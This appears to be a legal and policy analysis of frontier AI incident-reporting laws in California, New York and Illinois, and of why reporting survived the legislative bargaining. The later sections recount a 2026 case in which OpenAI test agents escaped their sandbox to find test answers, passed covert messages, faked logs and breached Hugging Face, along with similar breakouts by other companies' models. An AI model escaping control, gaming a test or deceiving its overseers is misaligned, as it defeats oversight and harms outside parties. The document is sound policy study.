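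SB 53's sponsors called it a "low-burden" regime that required little beyond what companies already did voluntarily. Sponsors can be expected to say this, but Anthropic, which would have to comply, also wrote in a letter that the bill would formalize practices the company and many other frontier companies already followed. Its examples were published safety policies and reports on new models, so the letter is weaker evidence about the burden of reporting incidents to a government.

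### One incident in three states

Anthropic also complained about duplication in its letter. Although it supported SB 53, it wrote that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their laws.

Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model that it offers in all three states, and the model makes a machine injure a warehouse worker. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers have strong evidence of what happened. If that counts as discovery in California, the developer must file the following.

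| Due | Recipient | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, Tuesday 2 March | Police or another suitable authority | Emergency notice, only if someone is in imminent danger |
| Noon, Thursday 4 March | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Report with the four entries |
| Noon, Thursday 4 March | Illinois's emergency management agency | The same |
| Noon, Thursday 4 March | Illinois Attorney General | The same |
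| Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES | The same |

One emergency notice may be enough for all three states, because the right authority to notify depends on the incident. If the worker was hurt in Nevada, the Nevada police would be an obvious choice.

The developer can write one report and send it four times. Its lawyers still have to compare three statutes, but the differences are small. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk lists fraud among the acts that count, while SB 53 lists theft by false pretense. Later findings create more work because a developer that wants a consistent record has to amend all four reports.

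Regular filings are likely to create more duplication than incident reports. The New York State Senate's text sets up a channel for the same summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to California. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, lists periodic summaries, disclosure statements and fees among the duties in Illinois. When the trade coalition complained in September 2025 about how often developers had to report, it was referring to California's quarterly summaries.

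The states could remove most of the duplication in incident reporting by accepting a common form through a single portal. They would not have to change their definitions or deadlines, and each office could still receive its own copy.

### A federal rule in place of California's

SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can comply with instead of California's incident-reporting requirements. The federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document's purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California.

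A developer that wants to use the federal rule must first declare its intent to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard, but failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. This matters most for guidance, which is often voluntary under federal law. A large developer that chose to follow designated guidance and then ignored it could face a penalty from California, even if no federal agency could punish the developer. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

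The committee hoped this might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. But Cal OES needs a suitable federal rule to designate, and none existed when Davis Polk wrote its guide to the New York law. CIRCIA, the federal cyber-incident law, will be a poor candidate even after its rule is final. It would cover some attacks involving a frontier model, but it wasn't written to detect catastrophic risk from AI, and it wouldn't cover a model that deceives its developer without causing a cyber incident.

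California's decision wouldn't bind New York or Illinois. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services would be the natural body to coordinate with a federal regulator. BillTrack50's summary of the Illinois act mentions "interoperability with certain regulatory regimes", which suggests some form of mutual acceptance. If Cal OES alone accepted a federal report, the developer in the warehouse example would still have to file three state reports by Thursday, along with the federal one.

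## Why incident reporting stayed in the laws

SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act all require developers to report serious incidents to the state. But legislators dropped some other proposals for frontier models before passing a bill, lost others when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and gave up more in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

### Which provisions survived

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
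|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, for large developers | Yes, with redactions | Yes, for large developers |
| Outside audits | Yes, every year | No; the July 2025 amendments had them from 2030 | No; the bill as introduced had them | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No; the July amendments required only disclosure | No | No |
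| Duty of care or limits on release | Reasonable care, and no release of a model with an unreasonable risk | No | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes, for employees but not contractors | No; the bill as introduced had them | No |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No |

Published safety frameworks also appear in all four texts, although the term in SB 1047 and the June text was "safety and security protocols". A good explanation of why incident reporting stayed should therefore also explain why the frameworks stayed.

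The four texts aren't independent decisions, because Senator Wiener wrote both California bills and New York's drafters copied SB 1047's reporting rule and, for the final law, most of SB 53. Legislators made the most informative choices when California replaced the vetoed bill in 2025 and when New York renegotiated the RAISE Act that December.

According to MultiState, Assemblymember Alex Bores listed four aims for New York's bill in a memo: AI companies should have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The legislature removed the outside review and the employee protections before passing the bill, but the safety plan and incident disclosure reached the final law. Bores's office believed that state labor law already provided most of those employee protections, so their removal may not reflect much opposition.

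(The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) credits the New York bill with whistleblower protections, backed by penalties of $10,000 per violation. The committee linked to an earlier print of the bill, which probably explains the conflict with MultiState's account.)

### Criticism of reporting in 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 criticized incident reporting mainly in the bill's early months. In a March 2024 letter to legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other trade groups called the reporting requirements unreasonable and vague (CalChamber, 2024). At the time, the bill's definition of an incident included "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, but the bill didn't define "unsafe". The groups also argued that a company that released its model openly would have to monitor everything other people did with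 it.

The bill that passed in August had changed on both points. It no longer used the word "unsafe", an event had to increase the risk of critical harm to be reportable, and the reporting duty covered altered versions of a model only if the developer controlled them. The California Chamber of Commerce urged legislators to vote no that month. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) objected to the shutdown requirement, the customer checks, the breadth of "critical harms" and liability for what others did with a model, but didn't list incident reporting among its objections.

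The chamber may still have disliked the reporting rule, since a floor alert has to be short and can't list every objection. It evidently thought other complaints would win more votes. Its complaint about "critical harm" also applied indirectly to reporting, because the definition of an incident depended on that term.

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected directly to incident reporting. The association said the developer of an original model would also have to report incidents affecting derivative versions, which it called burdensome and presented as unfair to start-ups. But few start-ups could have afforded the $100 million training run that brought an original model under the bill.

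Much of the public argument was about other provisions or the bill as a whole. Fortune's July coverage of the dispute (2024) described the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, the annual audits and the certification of compliance. In August, Wiener replied to a letter from OpenAI opposing the bill. He said in a statement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, that the company hadn't criticized a single provision. Wiener had an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that badly wanted to avoid incident reports would probably have mentioned them.

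Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) didn't mention incident reporting either. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them. A smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" to a large model's most basic functions, even when nobody used the model in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and said developers must adopt safety protocols.

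The governor's silence on incident reporting doesn't prove that he approved of it, because his objection to the thresholds applied to every duty in SB 1047. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing used to train them. The two bills differ far more in what they require of developers than in how they select models, so SB 1047's stringency was probably a larger obstacle than its thresholds.

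### What the expert report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill, but it included a separate chapter on incident reporting, under the medical term "adverse event reporting".

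They argued that even well-designed safety rules can't prevent every serious failure, so governments need a way to learn about the failures that occur. They said reports can reveal harms that regulators didn't anticipate, prompt companies to fix problems before they cause expensive accidents, and help government and industry coordinate a response. They added that reporting is comparatively cheap, because a company pays for it only when an incident occurs.

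The report acknowledged that a government has to define reportable events clearly and pay people to read and investigate the reports. The group cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would spend billions of dollars over 10 years on mandatory cyber-incident reporting, though that program covers far more companies than train frontier models. It also warned that companies may not report even when the law requires it, and some evidence suggests this happens with reactions to vaccines. It suggested that reporting works better when companies share the regulator's interest in finding a problem, or when the law gives them some protection for reporting it.

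SB 53 takes reports from both developers and the public, and it also follows the group's advice to start with a narrow definition of an incident. The group worried that a broad definition would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones.

But the group wanted officials to revise the definition as they reviewed incoming reports. It suggested that legislators might let an agency widen the definition without a new law. As a precedent, it noted that California had amended its data-breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information. SB 53 adopted the narrow initial definition but included no such mechanism for expanding it. The California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions covers models and developers but not critical safety incidents.

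In supporting reporting, the group also drew on earlier advice to the federal government from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Some of the same people wrote both documents, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

### Votes, supporters and opponents in California

Most of SB 53's unanimous votes came before the bill included incident reporting. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis records votes of 13–0, 13–0 and 6–0 in three Senate committees between March and May 2025, followed by 37–0 on the Senate floor. At that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the reporting duty in the Assembly in July, after the working group published its final report.

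The Assembly's votes are therefore more informative. The privacy committee approved the expanded bill 10–0, and the full Assembly passed it on 12 September by 45–7, a provisional count from before the roll call was available. But these members were also voting on the whole bill, so one who disliked the reporting rule could have supported the bill for the sake of CalCompute. Lopsided votes also hadn't protected SB 1047, which the Senate passed 32–1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

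Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included labor unions, AI safety organizations, the University of California and Anthropic. In the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, Anthropic listed the 15-day incident report among the bill's requirements and praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also argued that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company that already discloses a lot also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to have the same duty.

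Senator Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing the industry's voluntary commitments into law. It named commitments to test models and adopt safety protocols, but not to report incidents to a state agency. The argument therefore supports the bill's requirement to publish frameworks better than its requirement to report incidents.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill in September. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. In their letter, these three groups asked for more flexibility in the 15-day deadline but did not ask legislators to remove incident reporting.

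By then the legislature had conceded a lot to the opponents. Besides narrowing which incidents must be reported and dropping the audits, it had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and barred local governments from regulating frontier models.

### The bargain in New York

In New York, Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a near-copy of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she at first treated it as her best offer, while legislators considered it too weak to accept. Her proposal gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and only required them to report one that had definitely happened.

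| Issue | Legislature's June text | Hochul's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Evidence needed | Reasonable belief | A definite incident | Reasonable belief |
| Kinds of incident | Mostly events that show increased risk | SB 53's definition | SB 53's definition |
| Which companies | Based on training costs | Based mainly on revenue | Based mainly on revenue |
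| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| State body | Existing offices | Following California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislators also changed some of the wording on safety plans. Developers must describe their measures in detail and explain how they "handle" risks, where California's law uses the word "approach".

The law firm Fisher Phillips called the reporting timeline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Neither side seems to have proposed dropping incident reporting itself. Hochul's text had a reporting duty because California's law had one, so the two sides only had to agree on the duty's terms.

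The legislators recovered the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test but not their definition of an incident. The final law therefore leaves out most near misses, such as a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, which made this a poor trade if the aim was to learn about them quickly. Route Fifty described the ban on risky releases and the cost threshold as the sponsors' major losses but didn't mention the definition. The definition may have been easier to give up because a news story can easily compare deadlines, while the effect of a few words about injury is much harder to see.

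### Five possible explanations

At least five explanations could account for the survival of incident reporting. Each also predicts something about the other provisions.

- Reporting is cheap because incidents are rare. If cost decided the matter, duties that create work every year should have done worse.
- The reports are confidential. If that mattered most, legislators should have been readier to drop rules that make developers publish information.
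- Other industries already report incidents. If precedent was enough, other safety rules that are common elsewhere should have survived too.
- Reporting doesn't restrict development or release. On this view, legislators should have dropped the rules that do and kept the rest.
- Experts endorsed it, which gave legislators political cover. They should then have kept the experts' other recommendations as well.

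The table compares these predictions with what happened to six provisions in California between SB 1047 and SB 53. The answers are necessarily rough.

| Provision | Result | Seldom creates work? | Confidential? | Common in other industries? | Leaves development and release alone? | Endorsed by the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published frameworks | Kept | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
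| Whistleblower protections | Kept | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Dropped | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Dropped | No | Not applicable | Yes | Partly | Not among the key principles |
| Ban on risky releases | Dropped | No | Not applicable | Yes | No | Not among the key principles |

Precedent is the weakest explanation, because the requirements California dropped had precedents in other industries too. Public companies hire outside auditors, nuclear reactors must be able to shut down, and drug companies can't sell a new drug until the government approves it. Precedent probably helped a little by giving drafters deadlines and forms to copy. It also made incident reporting easier to defend, because Bommasani and colleagues could point to existing systems for aircraft, cars, vaccines and cyberattacks.

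Confidentiality seems to be why the legislature kept the risk assessments for internal use in SB 53, while dropping the requirement that developers publish them. It may also have made incident reports easier to accept, but there is less evidence for that. It doesn't explain why legislators kept the safety frameworks, which developers must publish. It also doesn't explain why opponents of SB 1047 said so little about incident reports by August 2024, since that bill didn't exempt the reports from public-records law.

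The cost explanation fits better if it refers to the extra cost of each requirement rather than to how rarely incidents happen. Writing a safety framework takes continuous work, but the largest developers had already written one, so the law added little cost. Audits would have been a new yearly expense. Cost is a weaker explanation for the New York negotiations, because if incidents are so rare that reporting costs almost nothing, it shouldn't matter much whether a developer has three days or 15. The deadline probably mattered because of what could follow a report. A company may have to tell the state about a serious failure before it understands the cause, and that report could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. The extra 12 days would help a company in that position a lot, even if it never expects to need them.

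Expert endorsement fits the timing in California well. SB 53 had no incident reporting when the Senate voted in May 2025, and Wiener added it within weeks of the final report. The governor had commissioned that report, so vetoing a bill for following it would have been awkward. But the endorsement can't explain why the duty was in SB 1047, which the legislature passed almost 10 months before the report came out. Legislators also followed the report selectively. They dropped outside audits although the report favored independent assessment, and they adopted a revenue threshold although it cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Trade groups also quoted the report when they argued against parts of SB 53.

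Incident reporting probably stayed in the laws mainly because it leaves developers free to build and release what they like. Newsom objected to stringent standards and then signed a bill that mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic made the same distinction in its letter. New York gave up its ban on risky releases but kept its disclosure rules. Audits are the main exception, since they were dropped even though an auditor can criticize a company but cannot stop a release. Audits would have let an outsider examine the company's compliance every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong. With an incident report, the company decides whether an event qualifies and writes the account itself. Legislators seem to have kept duties that left developers this control.

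These explanations overlap, and six provisions in one state are too little evidence to distinguish them clearly. Knowing what companies told legislators in private would help, because public letters show only the arguments a trade group was willing to sign. A group that feared incident reports might not want to explain why in public.

### Agreement, or a narrower duty?

The lack of opposition could mean companies agreed that the state should hear about serious incidents. It could also mean legislators removed the parts companies disliked until little was left to oppose. The record gives some support to both readings.

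SB 1047 is the best evidence that industry agreed with incident reporting. Its reporting duty was considerably broader than SB 53's and had a considerably shorter deadline, yet the California Chamber of Commerce didn't mention reporting in its floor alert. However, the bill also exposed developers to liability for other people's use of their models and could have kept a model off the market. The Chamber may have left reporting out because lobbyists get little time with legislators and would naturally raise those objections first.

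SB 53 makes it possible to check whether companies had accepted a broad reporting duty, because from the start the bill had no release ban. In July 2025, the trade groups attacked the duty's triggers and deadline. This suggests that reporting had attracted so little attention in 2024 partly because the rest of that year's bill was more threatening.

Later events support the same conclusion. After the legislature narrowed the definition of an incident to address opposition, the trade groups no longer complained about vague triggers for incident reports in their September letter.

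There was probably agreement that a developer should tell the state after a frontier model has badly hurt people. There was much less agreement that it should report a theft or a loss of control that hadn't hurt anyone yet. Because all these bills used the same name for the duty, more of it appears to have survived than actually did.

### Federal proposals and company positions

Some federal proposals would have removed state reporting duties without replacing them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of many state AI laws for 10 years but contained no federal incident-reporting rule for frontier developers. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban.

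President Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the order relied on federal lawsuits and the threat of reduced broadband funding. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could include incident reports, but the order didn't require it to. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act about a week later.

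Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the New York law after its terms moved closer to California's. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company still preferred a single national safety standard but called the combination of the two states a big step in the right direction. OpenAI's support for the whole law implies that it could accept the 72-hour reporting deadline, though Lehane didn't mention the deadline in his statement.

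Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law concentrated on safety frameworks, reports on new models and whistleblower protection. Incident reporting was more prominent in California's SB 53, which the company endorsed two months later. OpenAI went further in August 2026, calling for California to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Some in the industry opposed even the state laws. Leading the Future, a political group that raises money to oppose AI regulation, called the earlier version of the RAISE Act part of a patchwork that would help China win the AI race. According to Andrews, the group planned to campaign against Bores when he ran for Congress. Like most opponents in both states, it objected to state regulation in general and didn't single out the incident reports.

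## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down, then disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and made that public soon afterwards.

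KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the test. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they broke out to look for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

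METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. METR reported that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board they were using, and 700 joined the attack.

Neither outlet reports a death or an injury, and KQED wrote in July that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken customers' data. OpenAI therefore suffered a serious failure of control without the physical harm that most parts of SB 53's definition require.

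### What California officials said

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a state hearing on the attack. He said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

SB 53 plainly doesn't cover a criminal's theft of OpenAI's customer list, although that would be a cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. It is much less obvious that SB 53 excludes a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks someone else, so the Hugging Face intrusion may still have been reportable.

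Snow testified 16 days before METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August. Unless OpenAI had already told Cal OES about the faked logs, he answered before the agency had the best evidence that the incident qualified. His opinion doesn't bind the Attorney General, who enforces the law, though OpenAI could cite it to show that it had acted in good faith.

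At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Compliance is hard to check if almost nothing is reportable, because a company that files no reports may be complying fully. The reports are also confidential, so an outsider can't distinguish that company from one that is hiding an incident.

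### SB 53, clause by clause

The weights clause doesn't apply, because nobody was hurt.

The agents' conduct fits two of the three kinds listed in the catastrophe clause: a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. But the intrusion does not meet the clause's requirement for scale. Stolen data could count toward the damage, since the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines property as "tangible or intangible", but there is no sign of a loss anywhere near $1 billion. The argument that part of a larger risk materialized is no stronger here than in the hypothetical chemical attack that kills 40 people.

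OpenAI seems to have lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control clause also requires a death or injury.

That leaves the deception clause, which requires no harm. The clause covers unreleased models, so this one counts if its training used enough computing power. Faking activity logs is a deceptive technique, and since OpenAI ran the test, the logs were presumably meant to inform OpenAI. It remains unclear whether the exclusion for evaluations applies and whether the manner of the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

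#### Was this an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior?

Only the deception clause of SB 53 has an exclusion, and it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Two news outlets overstated the exclusion. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

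OpenAI could answer that the two are hard to separate. Hackers cover their tracks, so a company that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack should expect some concealment. The statute also refers to the "context" of an evaluation, which might include everything the models did because of the test, even on another company's servers.

The first half of this answer is somewhat persuasive, but a hacking test is designed to elicit attempts to hide from the target, not from the company running the test. OpenAI told the models to hack, but didn't tell them to leave the test environment or deceive the staff watching them. If "context" covered everything that followed from a test, it would hardly matter what the test was designed to elicit. The better reading is that the exclusion doesn't apply.

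#### Did the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk?

The case against reporting is stronger on this question. The agents were trying to score well on a test. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were preparing to damage a power grid or help with a weapon, and Hugging Face stopped them on its own. OpenAI could reasonably argue that cheating on a test, even by criminal means, doesn't show that mass death or a billion dollars of damage has become more likely.

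On the other hand, the statute's test depends on what the manner of the deception demonstrates, and the manner here was alarming. Hundreds of agents coordinated through messages their developer hadn't authorized, some falsified the records the developer would have used to catch them, and together they broke into a real company. Their goal was trivial, but a group of agents able to do this to get test answers could do it for a more harmful goal, and the developer's monitoring would be no better at stopping them.

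The second argument seems somewhat better, mainly because the conduct fell within two of the kinds listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But a company could reasonably disagree, because "material increase" is not defined. Cal OES could have explained publicly why it thought the clause was not met, which would have helped every other developer that has to make the same decision.

### The same facts under the other texts

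#### SB 1047 and Senator Wiener's claim

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Two of the bill's four routes to coverage fit. One is autonomous behavior that no user requested, which fits if OpenAI's staff count as the users in an internal test. The other is the critical failure of a technical control, which fits because the isolation around the test was such a control and failed critically. The route for escaped weights probably doesn't fit, since the agents could attack other computers while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

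SB 1047's reporting requirement had no exception that would have helped OpenAI. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a developer could use a model solely for training or reasonable evaluation before completing its risk assessment. The drafters therefore knew how to exempt evaluations but didn't do so in the reporting paragraph.

Whichever route applied, SB 1047 also required that the incident increase the risk of a critical harm. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, but the bill's critical harms also included sufficiently damaging crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, whatever the target.

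OpenAI's best argument would have been that the attack only revealed an existing weakness. That argument is less persuasive here than it would be for an agent that deleted a few log entries. During the attack, hundreds of agents were active on the internet with no filters and a set of stolen credentials, which made a very costly accident more likely than a week earlier. Wiener is probably right, but the case is less certain than he suggests.

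It is harder to show that a report under SB 1047 would have changed much in July, because the Attorney General would have received it at about the time OpenAI made its public disclosure. The bill's supporters have a better case on its other provisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told Mission Local that the state could already have been working on mandatory audits and on requiring companies to prevent a loss of control.

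#### New York and Illinois

New York's June 2025 text covers the intrusion most clearly, because an attack could qualify even if it only revealed a danger. The text also counts harm from crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. This avoids a difficulty in federal hacking law that *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes. Prosecutors have to prove that somebody accessed a computer intentionally, and it is hard to identify a responsible person when an AI system acts by itself. Some doubt would remain about whether a theft of test answers was evidence of a risk to 100 people or $1 billion. However, New York had replaced this text four months before the attack.

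New York's final law and the Illinois act will take effect in January 2027 with SB 53's definition, so an identical attack next year would raise the same argument about the deception clause. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Unlike SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws have a reasonable-belief rule, so in a doubtful case a developer can't wait to report until it has settled every question about what the deception demonstrated.

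The table gives the results, with due dates that assume the clock started on 20 July and that each text applied.

| Text | Reportable? | Main doubt | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably | Did the attack increase the risk or reveal it? | 23 July |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Very probably | Is it evidence of a risk on the required scale? | 23 July |
| SB 53 | Arguable, under the deception clause only | Does the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk? | 4 August |
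| RAISE Act, final text | Arguable, as in SB 53 | The same | 23 July |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Arguable, as in SB 53 | The same | 23 July |

If the deception clause did apply in California, the 15-day period may have started later than 20 July. OpenAI knew on that day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the clause requires that they deceived OpenAI. If the company learned of the faked logs only when METR published its findings on 26 August, the period would have ended on 10 September.

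None of these laws requires the victim to report. From 16 July to 20 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but OpenAI hadn't yet connected it to its own agents, so no developer had a deadline. Any report from Hugging Face to Cal OES would have been voluntary.

### The warning signs in May

OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. A reasonable-belief rule could have made the deadline much earlier. Even if the evidence became strong enough only on 31 May, a 72-hour report would have been due on 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, the report would have been due on 15 June if strong evidence counts as discovery.

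It is unknown whether the evidence was ever strong enough. "Irregular activity" could mean an agent that had reached the internet and hidden it, or a few odd entries that an engineer would reasonably attribute to a fault. The activity would also have had to count as an incident to start the clock. Under SB 1047, it might have qualified simply because agents got around their isolation. Under the enacted laws, OpenAI would have needed evidence of deception that also showed increased catastrophic risk.

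METR and Redwood couldn't answer this question because OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. Calvin said it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Even a brief report from early June would have given a state official a date and a description to compare with later accounts.

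If the signs were in logs that nobody had read, a company that missed them in May wouldn't have been late to report in June under any of the 72-hour rules. Only a reasonable-diligence rule, like the one for medical records, would have held it responsible for not reading the logs.

### Similar cases in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of several similar incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and infiltrated three outside organizations. Meta disclosed a similar breakout. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these.

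Fischer and Presta describe two more incidents. An OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, and the company waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The last case is the mildest. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

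Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these cases, so again only the deception clause could apply. The accounts don't meet it, because they describe models gaining access they shouldn't have had, but not deceiving their own developers. Google's case shows another gap, because the clause covers deception "against the frontier developer". If Gemini had hidden its actions from the outside laboratory, Google could have argued that the model had deceived somebody else.

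SB 1047 and the June 2025 text would have covered more of these events, though probably not all. Breaking into several companies without being asked is good evidence of a dangerous ability. The visa applications were also autonomous behavior that nobody had requested, but they are hard to connect with mass casualties.

OpenAI later apologized for its handling of the Australian breach. It said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. This is close to the reasoning behind a reasonable-belief rule.

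### OpenAI's proposal and the researchers' replies

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security.

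The proposal would add the missing duty to look for incidents. The word "could" also matters because it would make an event count before anyone had lost data. The proposal would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack, and it would cover most of the similar cases.

But the definition closely matches the July attack. It wouldn't cover the theft of OpenAI's own model weights, or an agent that disables monitoring but stays inside the company's systems. It probably wouldn't cover the visa applications either, since the model used a public form and took nothing confidential. The wording Engadget quotes also provides for monitoring but doesn't mention reporting to the state, so the legislature would have to add that requirement.

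OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session. The amendment evidently didn't pass, because in November officials were still proposing to replace the 15-day deadline.

GovAI, a research organization, published broader proposals on 18 September in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which treats the Hugging Face case as evidence that the existing rules have gaps. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and specify which data developers must preserve. Those last two proposals bear directly on the warning signs in May, because a duty to keep logs would preserve the evidence, and investigators whose terms the company didn't set could ask when its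 staff first understood what was happening.

GovAI also suggests testing a safe harbor, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI's experience gives that idea some support. The company published a report on the attack and let outsiders investigate, and California sued it less than three months later. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that saying less is safer. A safe harbor would have to be limited, though, or a company could escape responsibility for careless testing just by reporting it.

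Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report that 13 authors led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, took a more patient view on 10 November. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that produces evidence for later policies. California, it adds, will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The two points sit uneasily together, because the summer's most important evidence about AI risk came from voluntary disclosures and not from SB 53's incident reports. (Several people involved have since changed jobs. One author now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.)

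### Brussels and Washington

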